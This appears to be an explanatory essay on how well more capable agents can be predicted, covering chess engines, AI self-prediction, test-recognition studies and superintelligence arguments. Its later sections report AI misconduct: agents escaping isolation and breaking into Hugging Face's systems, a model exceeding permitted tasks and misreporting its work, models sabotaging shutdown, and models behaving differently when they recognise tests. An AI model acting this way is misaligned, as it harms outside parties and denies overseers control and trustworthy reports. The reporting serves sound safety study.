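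The network learned to reproduce these estimates from the position and the move alone. To play, it estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. Stockfish calculates its values by examining long sequences of possible replies, but the network never does this explicitly. It can't have memorised the answers, since nearly every game soon reaches a position no one has played before. Only 14.7% of the positions in the main test had appeared in training, and most of those came from the first few moves of a game.

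The largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, where solving a puzzle meant finding every move of the solution. Stockfish, with the settings used to produce the network's training data, solved 99.8%. In a tournament among programs, the network had an Elo rating of 2299 and Stockfish 2711. Under the Elo formula, that gap gives the network an expected score of about 9% in a game against Stockfish.

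The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. This rating isn't comparable to the tournament ratings, because the same network reached only 2299 on Lichess against other programs. But an imperfect imitation of a program can still be stronger than most of the people who might want to predict that program.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network can approximate Stockfish's search well, but not yet perfectly. Part of the gap may exist because Stockfish received the game's earlier moves, while the network received little more than the current position. The network therefore couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, so the researchers had to add a workaround. They suggest that closing the rest of the gap may require better designs or training methods, not just a larger network.

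The experiment is good evidence that a predictor can get much of the result of a long search without repeating it. But Stockfish had to evaluate billions of moves before the network could estimate the value of a new one, so this method saves computation only for someone who can first observe the target at great length. The network also predicted Stockfish imperfectly and played worse than it did, which fits Vinge's principle.

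Still, a stronger network is not necessarily better at imitating Stockfish. The same tournament included a network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned mostly by playing against itself. Without any search, this network's rating was 2418, more than 100 points above the network that had learned from Stockfish, though nobody had trained it to predict Stockfish's values. A stronger player may agree with Stockfish less often if it prefers other moves that are just as good.

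The Leela team published a detailed report on a newer network design at about the same time. Ruoss and colleagues cite it as the state of the art, and it compares the design with their networks. So 2299 is the result of one design from 2024 and doesn't establish a limit on how well a network can imitate a search.

### Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero

People can also learn to predict a stronger player better. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that people don't already have, then tried to teach those ideas to four leading grandmasters, including former world champions.

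A network such as AlphaZero's represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and searched for directions that involved as few of the numbers as possible and accounted for AlphaZero's plans. They kept a concept only if it contained something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if a second AI program that didn't know the concept got better at choosing moves after learning it from examples.

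For each remaining concept, they found positions in which it affected AlphaZero's choice. In one, most players would continue an attack on the king's side of the board by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side. According to its analysis, this is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in such positions on their own. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried to solve new positions based on the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the new positions than in the first set. Their comments suggested that they understood the plans and hadn't just memorised moves.

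Schut and colleagues tested only four grandmasters and compared them with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. But the study does show how a weaker player might learn to predict more of a stronger one's moves without a copy of it. The grandmasters had no access to AlphaZero's network during the test and couldn't have repeated its search in their heads. They had learned what kind of plan it tends to follow, and could recognise some new positions where that plan applied.

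This doesn't conflict with Vinge's principle. A grandmaster who correctly expects the queen to go to c1 can also play it there, so the lessons that made these players better at predicting AlphaZero should also have made them slightly better at chess. They would still lose to it, because they had learned only a few of its many ideas. The selection of concepts also favoured the grandmasters, because Schut and colleagues had already thrown out any concept that the second program couldn't learn from examples. Much of AlphaZero's strength may come from concepts like the ones they threw out.

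## How well can today's AI systems be predicted?

The developer of an AI system has its complete program and enough computers to run thousands of copies of it. No psychologist has this for a human mind. The developer can predict how a language model will answer a prompt by giving the same prompt to a copy, which will produce the same answer if the rounding and other running conditions also match. Developers are still often surprised by their systems, so prediction must require more than having a copy.

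People who try to predict today's AI systems are surprised fairly often, because they mostly want to know about situations that haven't come up yet or that come up too often to test individually. So they also use the system's past behaviour, its forecasts of what it will do, and statistics from smaller models and limited samples.

### What behaviour in one setting reveals about another

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much someone can predict by watching an AI system without looking inside it. They treat the system as an agent that acts as if it had an internal model of cause and effect, and that chooses whatever has the best expected result under that model, which is a mathematical version of Dennett's intentional stance. They also assume that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where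 it was observed, and that the observer knows how often each result follows each decision there.

When the setting changes, the agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because another is better under every internal model that fits the observations. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the ruled-out decision is the dangerous one.

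The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to help as many patients as possible recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer can't tell which type anyone is. So far, the AI has treated only patients who take no other drugs. It will now treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table shows who recovers under two internal models that the AI might have.

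| Type | Usual blood pressure | Without the drug: A / B | With the drug, model 1: A / B | With the drug, model 2: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | unhealthy | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | unhealthy | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | healthy | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | unhealthy | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |

The two models make the same predictions for every patient without the drug, so observing those patients could not distinguish the models. But with the drug, model 1 predicts that one patient in five will recover on A and four in five on B, so an AI with this model chooses B. Model 2 predicts four in five on A and two in five on B, so an AI with that model chooses A.

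The observer can also work out how far apart the treatments' success rates could be under any internal model that fits. Two patients in five already have healthy blood pressure, and the drug changes nothing for them. Both recover on B and one of them recovers on A. Nobody has seen how the other three respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is healthy. If all three would recover on A and none on B, the success rates are 4/5 for A and 2/5 for B, so B is worse by 0.4. In the opposite case, the rates are 1/5 for A and 5/5 for B, so A is worse by 0.8.

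The lower bound on B's advantage is therefore −0.4, and the lower bound on A's is −0.8. The observer could rule out either one only if the other's lower bound were above zero. Both are negative, so the AI isn't even weakly predictable.

More relevant experience would change this. If nine patients in ten already had healthy blood pressure, and all nine recovered on B and none on A, B would be ahead by at least 0.8 whatever happened to the tenth. The observer could then be sure the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching the agent in several settings can narrow the range. But if the agent learns that something has changed without learning how, the observer can't rule out any decision, because each one is the best choice under some internal model that fits the observations.

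The observer also needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raised this problem with the example of their robot, which may have learned to like red instead of to find a red square. In the medical example, the AI might have its own idea of recovery that agrees with the real one in at least 90% of the cases where patients recover. The bounds then fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's goal relates to recovery, both fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observations are useless.

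These limits don't depend on the agent being cleverer than the observer. The medical AI only chooses between two treatments, yet a doctor who understands the disease far better than it does might still be unable to predict its choice, because the doctor lacks information about the AI's internal model. The limits also apply only to what is certain from observation alone, so a doctor who thought model 1 much more plausible than model 2 could still make a good guess. A developer can do better by testing a copy of the AI on patients who take the second drug, but only if someone has thought of that drug.

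### Can a model predict its own answers?

A language model is identical to itself, so if copying is the best way to predict, it should predict its own answers better than any other model can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* by asking models about responses they hadn't given. Typically, the researchers quoted the beginning of a sentence and asked the model what the second letter of its response would be if it were asked to complete the sentence. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then separately asked it to complete the sentence and checked its prediction against the result.

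Without training, the models predicted about as well as someone who always names the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 70B and GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same 30,000 examples of Llama's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the models swapped roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

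In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o to behave more like a different model but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate themselves. On this account, a model starts to compute the response it would give, then picks out the second letter. A model can't compose a whole story internally before writing its first word, which would explain why the models failed at questions about long responses, such as what the main character would be called in a story they wrote.

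The advantage also disappeared on a question closer to what developers want to know. Asked whether Llama would change its answer after a user replied "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers another explanation for results like these. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, which alone may explain why each predicts the other badly. Song and colleagues therefore included pairs of near-identical models, such as two that differ only in the random numbers their training started from. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared its answer with the probabilities that it and other models gave to the sentences. If models have special access to themselves, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than the near-identical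 model's. Among 21 models, they found no sign of this. Answers matched probabilities more closely when the two models were more similar, but a model's own probabilities had no further advantage.

These models had no training in predicting themselves, so the result doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the two studies together as showing that models predict themselves better than they predict other models. Its explanation is that a model predicting itself has the same learned concepts as its target, which doesn't require any awareness of its own processing. If Song and colleagues are right, a closely related model can predict a model about as well as that model can predict itself, so the predictor doesn't have to be an identical copy.

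More recent evidence is mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced a model's explanation of an answer with one from another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. But the replacements always came from a different family of models, so the experiment didn't include the nearly identical models that mattered in Song and colleagues' test.

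Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined studies in which models seemed to report facts about their internal states. They found that simple classifiers could identify the same facts from the input text alone, so the models may not have introspected. But they accept that the models Binder and colleagues trained may have had privileged access to themselves by simulating their own computation.

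### Forecasts of general tendencies

Developers are more likely to ask how often a model will lie under pressure than what the second letter of its response will be. They may also ask how often it will break a company's rules when it works as an agent, using tools and taking many steps to complete a task. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studied forecasts of such tendencies on nine sets of tests, using 12 model versions from six developers. For example, it measured how often each model gave up a correct answer when a user pushed back, separately for each academic subject, and asked the model to forecast these rates.

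They scored forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 if there is no relation. The table gives averages from Blandfort and Pawar.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model is asked about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model sees its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
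| Another model sees the same record | 0.28 |
| The model sees the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model sees the exact questions but is asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The best forecasts were made without asking the model anything. They were very good where models are similar, with a correlation of 0.89 for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. But on one test of whether agents follow a policy, the correlation was −0.09, so the forecasts were useless. Models differ most on tests of that kind, so a model's knowledge of itself would help most there, but the models' forecasts about themselves were also weak.

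The models' forecasts of harmful behaviour were also biased in their own favour, with estimates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. More advanced models were no better at predicting their own tendencies, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement. Training models on records of their own behaviour improved their predictions of the specific behaviours recorded, but it also changed those behaviours, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

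These findings are compatible with Binder and colleagues' result. A model may be able to compute the start of one short response internally, but it can't simulate hundreds of conversations that way to determine how often it gives in. People have similar difficulty estimating how often they interrupt others.

### Agents that expect to succeed

Agents also predict poorly whether their own work will succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks that required changing an average of 107 lines of code. A second copy of the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it worked. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of its solutions worked. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% and succeeded on 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%. Their developers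 have since released newer models.

Overconfidence on average would matter less if the estimates were higher for the solutions that worked. Kaddour and colleagues measured this with the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 after reviewing the finished work. They did slightly better when they estimated before anyone had attempted the task, perhaps because they had not yet seen a plausible-looking solution. These differences could be due to chance.

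Asking other models for a second opinion didn't help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were correct. Asking the reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount whether the solution worked or not, so it got no better at telling good solutions from bad ones.

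Someone who knew nothing about programming but had seen GPT-5.2-Codex's past results could predict a 35% chance of success on every task and be right on average. This person couldn't tell which tasks the model would complete, but the model could barely predict that itself.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five sets of tasks. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent had to predict how often a data analysis would give a more positive answer if repeated with slightly different but reasonable choices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual results when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when there was none. Most of the forecasts were cautious, between 30 and 70 out of 100.

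### Forecasts from small models and samples

Averages over a huge number of outputs are much easier to predict. A language model's loss is high if it gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the average loss of a model with N weights trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>.

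The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data became. DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.99. The formula predicts a lower loss, 1.94, for a model with only 70 billion weights but 1.4 trillion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. Other researchers later found that the published numbers in the formula didn't fit the data well, but the basic method has held up. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

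Researchers can't tell from a predicted loss what the model will be able to do. In 2024, Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI added a step that converts loss into accuracy on particular tests. Using small models trained with 1% as much computing, they predicted two larger models' scores to within two percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. On four other tests, their average error was 6.9 points.

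A different method predicts success on individual questions. In 2025, Lexin Zhou and colleagues rated thousands of questions from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge each one demands. They used a model's results on some questions to estimate the level it could handle on each scale, then predicted whether it would answer others correctly. Microsoft, which took part in the research, reported that the predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and a large Llama model. That figure is less impressive if a model gets most questions right, because always predicting success would then score well too.

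Neither method is suited to behaviour that almost never happens. If a model does nothing harmful in 3,000 test conversations, we can be about 95% confident that it will do something harmful in fewer than one in 1,000 similar conversations. Across 100 million conversations, that could still mean up to 100,000 harmful ones.

In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed a way to forecast rare harmful responses from a limited number of test prompts. Even a prompt that has never produced a harmful response has some probability of producing one, and researchers can estimate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one in 100 million chance of a harmful response, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. Increasing the number of prompts tenfold has halved the number of zeros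 in the odds, from eight to four. If this pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts will have a one in 100 chance. Jones and colleagues reported that 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. Developers can use such forecasts to anticipate problems that will appear after release, but the method assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the testers did.

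### When the copy recognises a test

Testing a model also means running a copy of it, but the test's input may contain signs that the situation isn't real. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise such signs. The researchers collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work, then asked each model which records were tests.

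The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three large American developers in the study, the newest model scored higher than the older ones.

This measures what models can recognise when asked, and they may recognise less unprompted. The real conversations came from public collections, which may differ from what a developer's customers send. The style of the model that wrote a conversation also affected the ratings. Every judging model rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use.

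Recognising a test can change how a model behaves, though it need not. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, in which researchers altered a model's reasoning about being in a test. The model took more covert actions when they suppressed this reasoning and fewer when they added it. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic found that making Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to mention a test made it misbehave more in some cases.

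*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which recognising a test changed models' behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. Developers therefore can't allow for the effect by making the same adjustment to every model's results. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave worse in a test because it can tell that its actions have no real consequences.

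Developers can't rely on models to mention that they have recognised a test, either. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that models very rarely mentioned this in its tasks, but treats that rate only as a lower limit on how often they recognised a test, since a model may do so without writing it down.

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make tests more realistic by taking real conversations, removing the last response, and having a new model write a replacement. The user's messages are real, but the earlier responses still come from an older model. When Li and colleagues had models replace up to nine of the last messages, the older model's style still affected how much the conversations seemed like tests.

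### Hugging Face and GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they escaped and reached outside systems while trying to complete their assignment, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

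OpenAI had the agents' complete program and was running them to learn what they could do. It still failed to predict the attack, and took a week after the attack ended to recognise that its own agents had carried it out. Having the program doesn't help a developer much if they haven't thought to look for a particular behaviour or aren't watching when it happens.

The number of agents also made prediction harder. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. Each agent's input included messages from the others, so a test of one agent working alone might have shown nothing unusual.

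METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Someone could have correctly predicted that the agents would try hard to get a good score, but easily have failed to foresee that this would lead them to another company's systems. The rules of chess limit what a program can do to win, but these agents had more options than their developer had expected.

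Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other such incidents that OpenAI has acknowledged, including a break-in at Australia's public health insurance system and more than 50 cases in which agents posted users' images to photo-sharing websites.

OpenAI found serious faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, and the company cancelled the release in late September.

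These tests showed OpenAI that the model was more likely than the previous one to exceed its instructions, but not what it would do for any particular user. This property prediction was enough for OpenAI to decide whether to release the model. We can't check how accurate the prediction was, because the model was never released to the public.

The same tests showed that the model had become better at completing difficult tasks. Digital Trends reports that it was less likely to stop before finishing, and that Jain described how hard it is to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. A forecast based only on capability would have missed the fault, which got worse even as the model became more capable.

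A test that finds a fault in a model is stronger evidence than one that finds none. A model that misleads its testers can do so in at least one situation, but a model that behaves well may have recognised the test or not met the situation that would cause trouble. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian article from 24 November, relays a report by the news site Axios, based on interviews with more than two dozen people, that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic have been harder to control in internal tests.

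OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable models and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. Even a developer who doesn't know what a model would do online can predict that it won't break into anyone's website if it has no connection. The developer doesn't need to understand the model's reasoning to predict this, but the isolation has to work, and it failed in July.

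## What can be predicted about a mind far more capable than one's own?

Someone playing chess against a much stronger program knows all the rules and that the program is trying to win. Outside games, people often know neither. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to cool a house or win an election, and a mind far more capable than any person might find ways nobody has thought of. It might also want something other than what people assume.

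### Plans that people wouldn't recognise

In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability that Yudkowsky describes, an agent has more strategies than people can hold in mind and also knows facts that people don't. It uses those facts to make plans that people wouldn't recognise as good even if they saw them in advance. His example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. She would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But she couldn't tell a drawing of an air conditioner from one of a machine that does nothing, because she doesn't know that compressing a gas heats it and letting it expand cools it.

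She might still predict the outcome. If she knows that the inventor wants the house to be cool and has succeeded at harder tasks, she can expect a cool house without understanding the drawing. She would be much less likely to foresee the side effects. For decades, many air conditioners used gases that damage the ozone layer, and she could not have inferred this from the inventor's wish for a cool house.

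Yudkowsky points out that even a machine playing tic-tac-toe may have options outside the rules. If it could use its circuits as a radio transmitter, it might get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. OpenAI's agents similarly went outside their assigned task when they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

People can sometimes predict the least that a more capable agent will achieve. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls an agent efficient if people can't foresee any mistake it will make. Such an agent's plan would work at least as well as any that a person could think of. If engineers know how to build a bridge for $10 million, an efficient agent that wants the cheapest possible bridge will spend no more than that.

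Predicting the most the agent could achieve is much harder. Arbital compares this to people in the 10th century trying to predict the limits of 20th-century technology from what they knew. Some limits apply to every mind, such as how far ahead chaos allows anyone to forecast the weather, but people can rely only on the limits they have discovered.

### Bostrom's three grounds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three grounds for predicting something about a superintelligence without simulating it: its design, what it inherits from a human mind, and the means useful for almost any goal.

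The simplest way to predict a far more capable mind is from its design. If programmers can give a system a particular goal and make it keep that goal, people can predict that the system will pursue it. They may be able to predict this before the system exists, if they know who will build it and what the builders want. The prediction is more reliable for a more capable system, because that system will be better at achieving its goal.

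This assumes that the programmers give the system the goal they intended. They may fail, or they may not understand the consequences of the goal they chose. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a superintelligence told to maximise happiness in the world. It might destroy all life and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts instead. Someone who knew its instructions word for word could still be badly wrong about the outcome.

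Prediction from inheritance applies to a digital mind made by scanning a human brain in great detail. The digital mind might keep the person's motives even after engineers greatly increased its abilities. If so, a friend of a woman devoted to her children could predict that her digital version would protect them, even if the friend understood none of its plans.

This assumes that motives survive both the scan and the later improvements. Bostrom warned that either could corrupt them. Even a perfect scan would leave some doubt, since nobody has seen how a person behaves with a thousand times the usual abilities.

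Language models learn from human writing, but this looser kind of inheritance may not make them predictable. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had received extra training on answers that were harmless individually but together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. When asked who it was, the model often claimed to be the chancellor of Germany or something similar. But it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" It had learned to bring up Hitler, but hadn't acquired a stable character that someone could use to predict it. Because the extra training was small and narrow, the result is only weak evidence about what models absorb from human writing as a whole.

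Bostrom's remaining ground for prediction doesn't require knowing an agent's final goal. An agent that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to prove theorems would both achieve less if someone switched them off, and more if they had more computers. Bostrom therefore expected agents with very different final goals to share some instrumental goals, which are goals they pursue as a means to something else. These include staying in existence, keeping their present final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He thought these predictions would become more useful as agents became more capable, because a more capable agent is more likely to notice that such means would help.

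The argument assumes that an agent chooses actions by their consequences and understands its situation well enough to see which actions would help. Arbital notes that an AI won't resist being switched off unless it knows it is a computer with an off switch and can work out from that what it should do.

A means that is useful for most goals may still not be worth pursuing in a particular situation. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what rational agents with randomly chosen desires would do. He found some bias towards preserving those desires, keeping options open and leaving less to chance, but none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. However, developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so a real system might be more or less likely to seek resources than Gallow's agents.

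People can also easily see an instrumental goal where there isn't one. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who asked AI models to work through a series of problems and also told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown program, which looked like self-preservation. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda clarified in the instructions that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the sabotage largely disappeared. This suggests that many of the models had misjudged which instruction mattered more. It doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, since a more capable agent might still come to protect itself.

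If Bostrom is right, people can predict that a superintelligence will try to avoid being switched off, but not how. He expected it to think of methods that people wouldn't, and thought it might discover useful means that no one knows about.

### Does training make an AI's goal known?

Predicting the outcome a far more capable mind will bring about depends heavily on knowing its goal. Suppose someone secretly changes the chess engine Stockfish so that it plays the move it rates worst. It still evaluates positions as well as before, but anyone who bets on it to win because of its skill will lose.

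Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers can't count on an AI's goals matching what they trained it for. They compare training to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour during training.

Langosco and colleagues (2022) observed this on a small scale. They trained an AI to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it had learned to go right instead of to find the coin.

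A more capable system may be harder to judge by its behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with a goal its developers don't want may still behave well because doing so helps it achieve that goal. For example, it may expect the developers to change the goal if they notice it. Its good behaviour is then weak evidence that it has the goal they intended.

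In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that the number of possible goals is no evidence of which one training will produce. They reject the claim that an AI will probably acquire a bad goal because so many bad goals fit its training. By the same reasoning, trained neural networks should nearly always fail on new examples, because there are vastly more ways for a network to fit its training examples and fail on new ones than to succeed on both. But trained networks usually do well on new examples.

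Counting goals isn't enough, but networks succeed on new examples mostly when those examples are similar to the ones in training. Langosco's AI also did well on new levels, as long as the coin was at the right-hand end. Training is therefore fairly good evidence of how a system will behave in familiar conditions, but weaker evidence about a system with new abilities, because those abilities can put it in situations that never came up in training.

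### Do more capable systems pursue goals more steadily?

Yudkowsky couldn't have predicted that his friend would get him to the airport if the friend had kept changing his mind about where to go. Predicting an outcome therefore requires the target to pursue its goal steadily as well as skilfully. In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that steadiness decreases with capability, contrary to what many people assume. He called this the hot mess theory. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence, and another group to rank them by how coherently they behaved. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

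Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study on which Sohl-Dickstein also worked, tested the theory on AI models by splitting their errors into two parts. Bias is the part that is the same in every attempt, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. For example, suppose a model writes the same piece of software many times, and the result passes a certain test in a fraction p of the attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared distance from a perfect score is 1 − p. The average score is p, which falls short by 1 − p, so

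error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance, or 1 − p = (1 − p)<sup>2</sup> + p(1 − p).

Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". In this example, it is p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p. The error-incoherence is 0 if the software fails the test every time, because the failure is consistent, and 0.5 if it fails half the time. They used this kind of calculation for programming tasks and a version based on logarithms for most of the multiple-choice questions.

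The researchers mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since surpassed all of these. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task.

The models made less consistent errors on tasks where they reasoned longer or took more actions. These tasks also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, although they were right about as often. Deliberately giving models more room to reason slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also helped, since an average of ten answers has a tenth of the variance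 of a single answer. But an agent can't average ten attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

The results for larger models were mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, the errors of larger ones were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

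Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, they are likely to do so in ways that look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a revised summary, they call the result about long tasks their most robust, and describe the relationship between a system's intelligence and how incoherent its errors are as inconsistent.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by coherence. A model that almost never fails can have high error-incoherence if its few errors are random, while a broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question has none. Another reader pointed out that unpredictable play is sometimes best. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random while still trying to win.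 One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise.

Graham and colleagues found that the measure itself can produce the apparent effect of model size. In the software example, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so a model that passes the test 90% of the time scores 0.9 and one that passes 10% scores 0.1. On multiple-choice questions, a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine has an error-incoherence of almost exactly 1, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and is right once scores only 0.125. As a larger model starts to get hard questions right some of the time, its error-incoherence can therefore rise even if its answers vary less.

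They then analysed the original data with four more common measures of consistency, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the largest model in each of three model families answered more consistently than the smallest by all four measures. This is a strong reason to reject the claim that larger models are less consistent.

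The result about longer reasoning is harder to dismiss. The long and short attempts at each question were about equally accurate, so a difference in accuracy can't easily explain it. But *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests the cause may lie in the questions. A long chain of reasoning can often make more of the answers look plausible than a short one, whoever does the reasoning. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that models lose track of their instructions during long tasks. Researchers could test this by repeating the instructions just before the model decides, but the post reports no such test.

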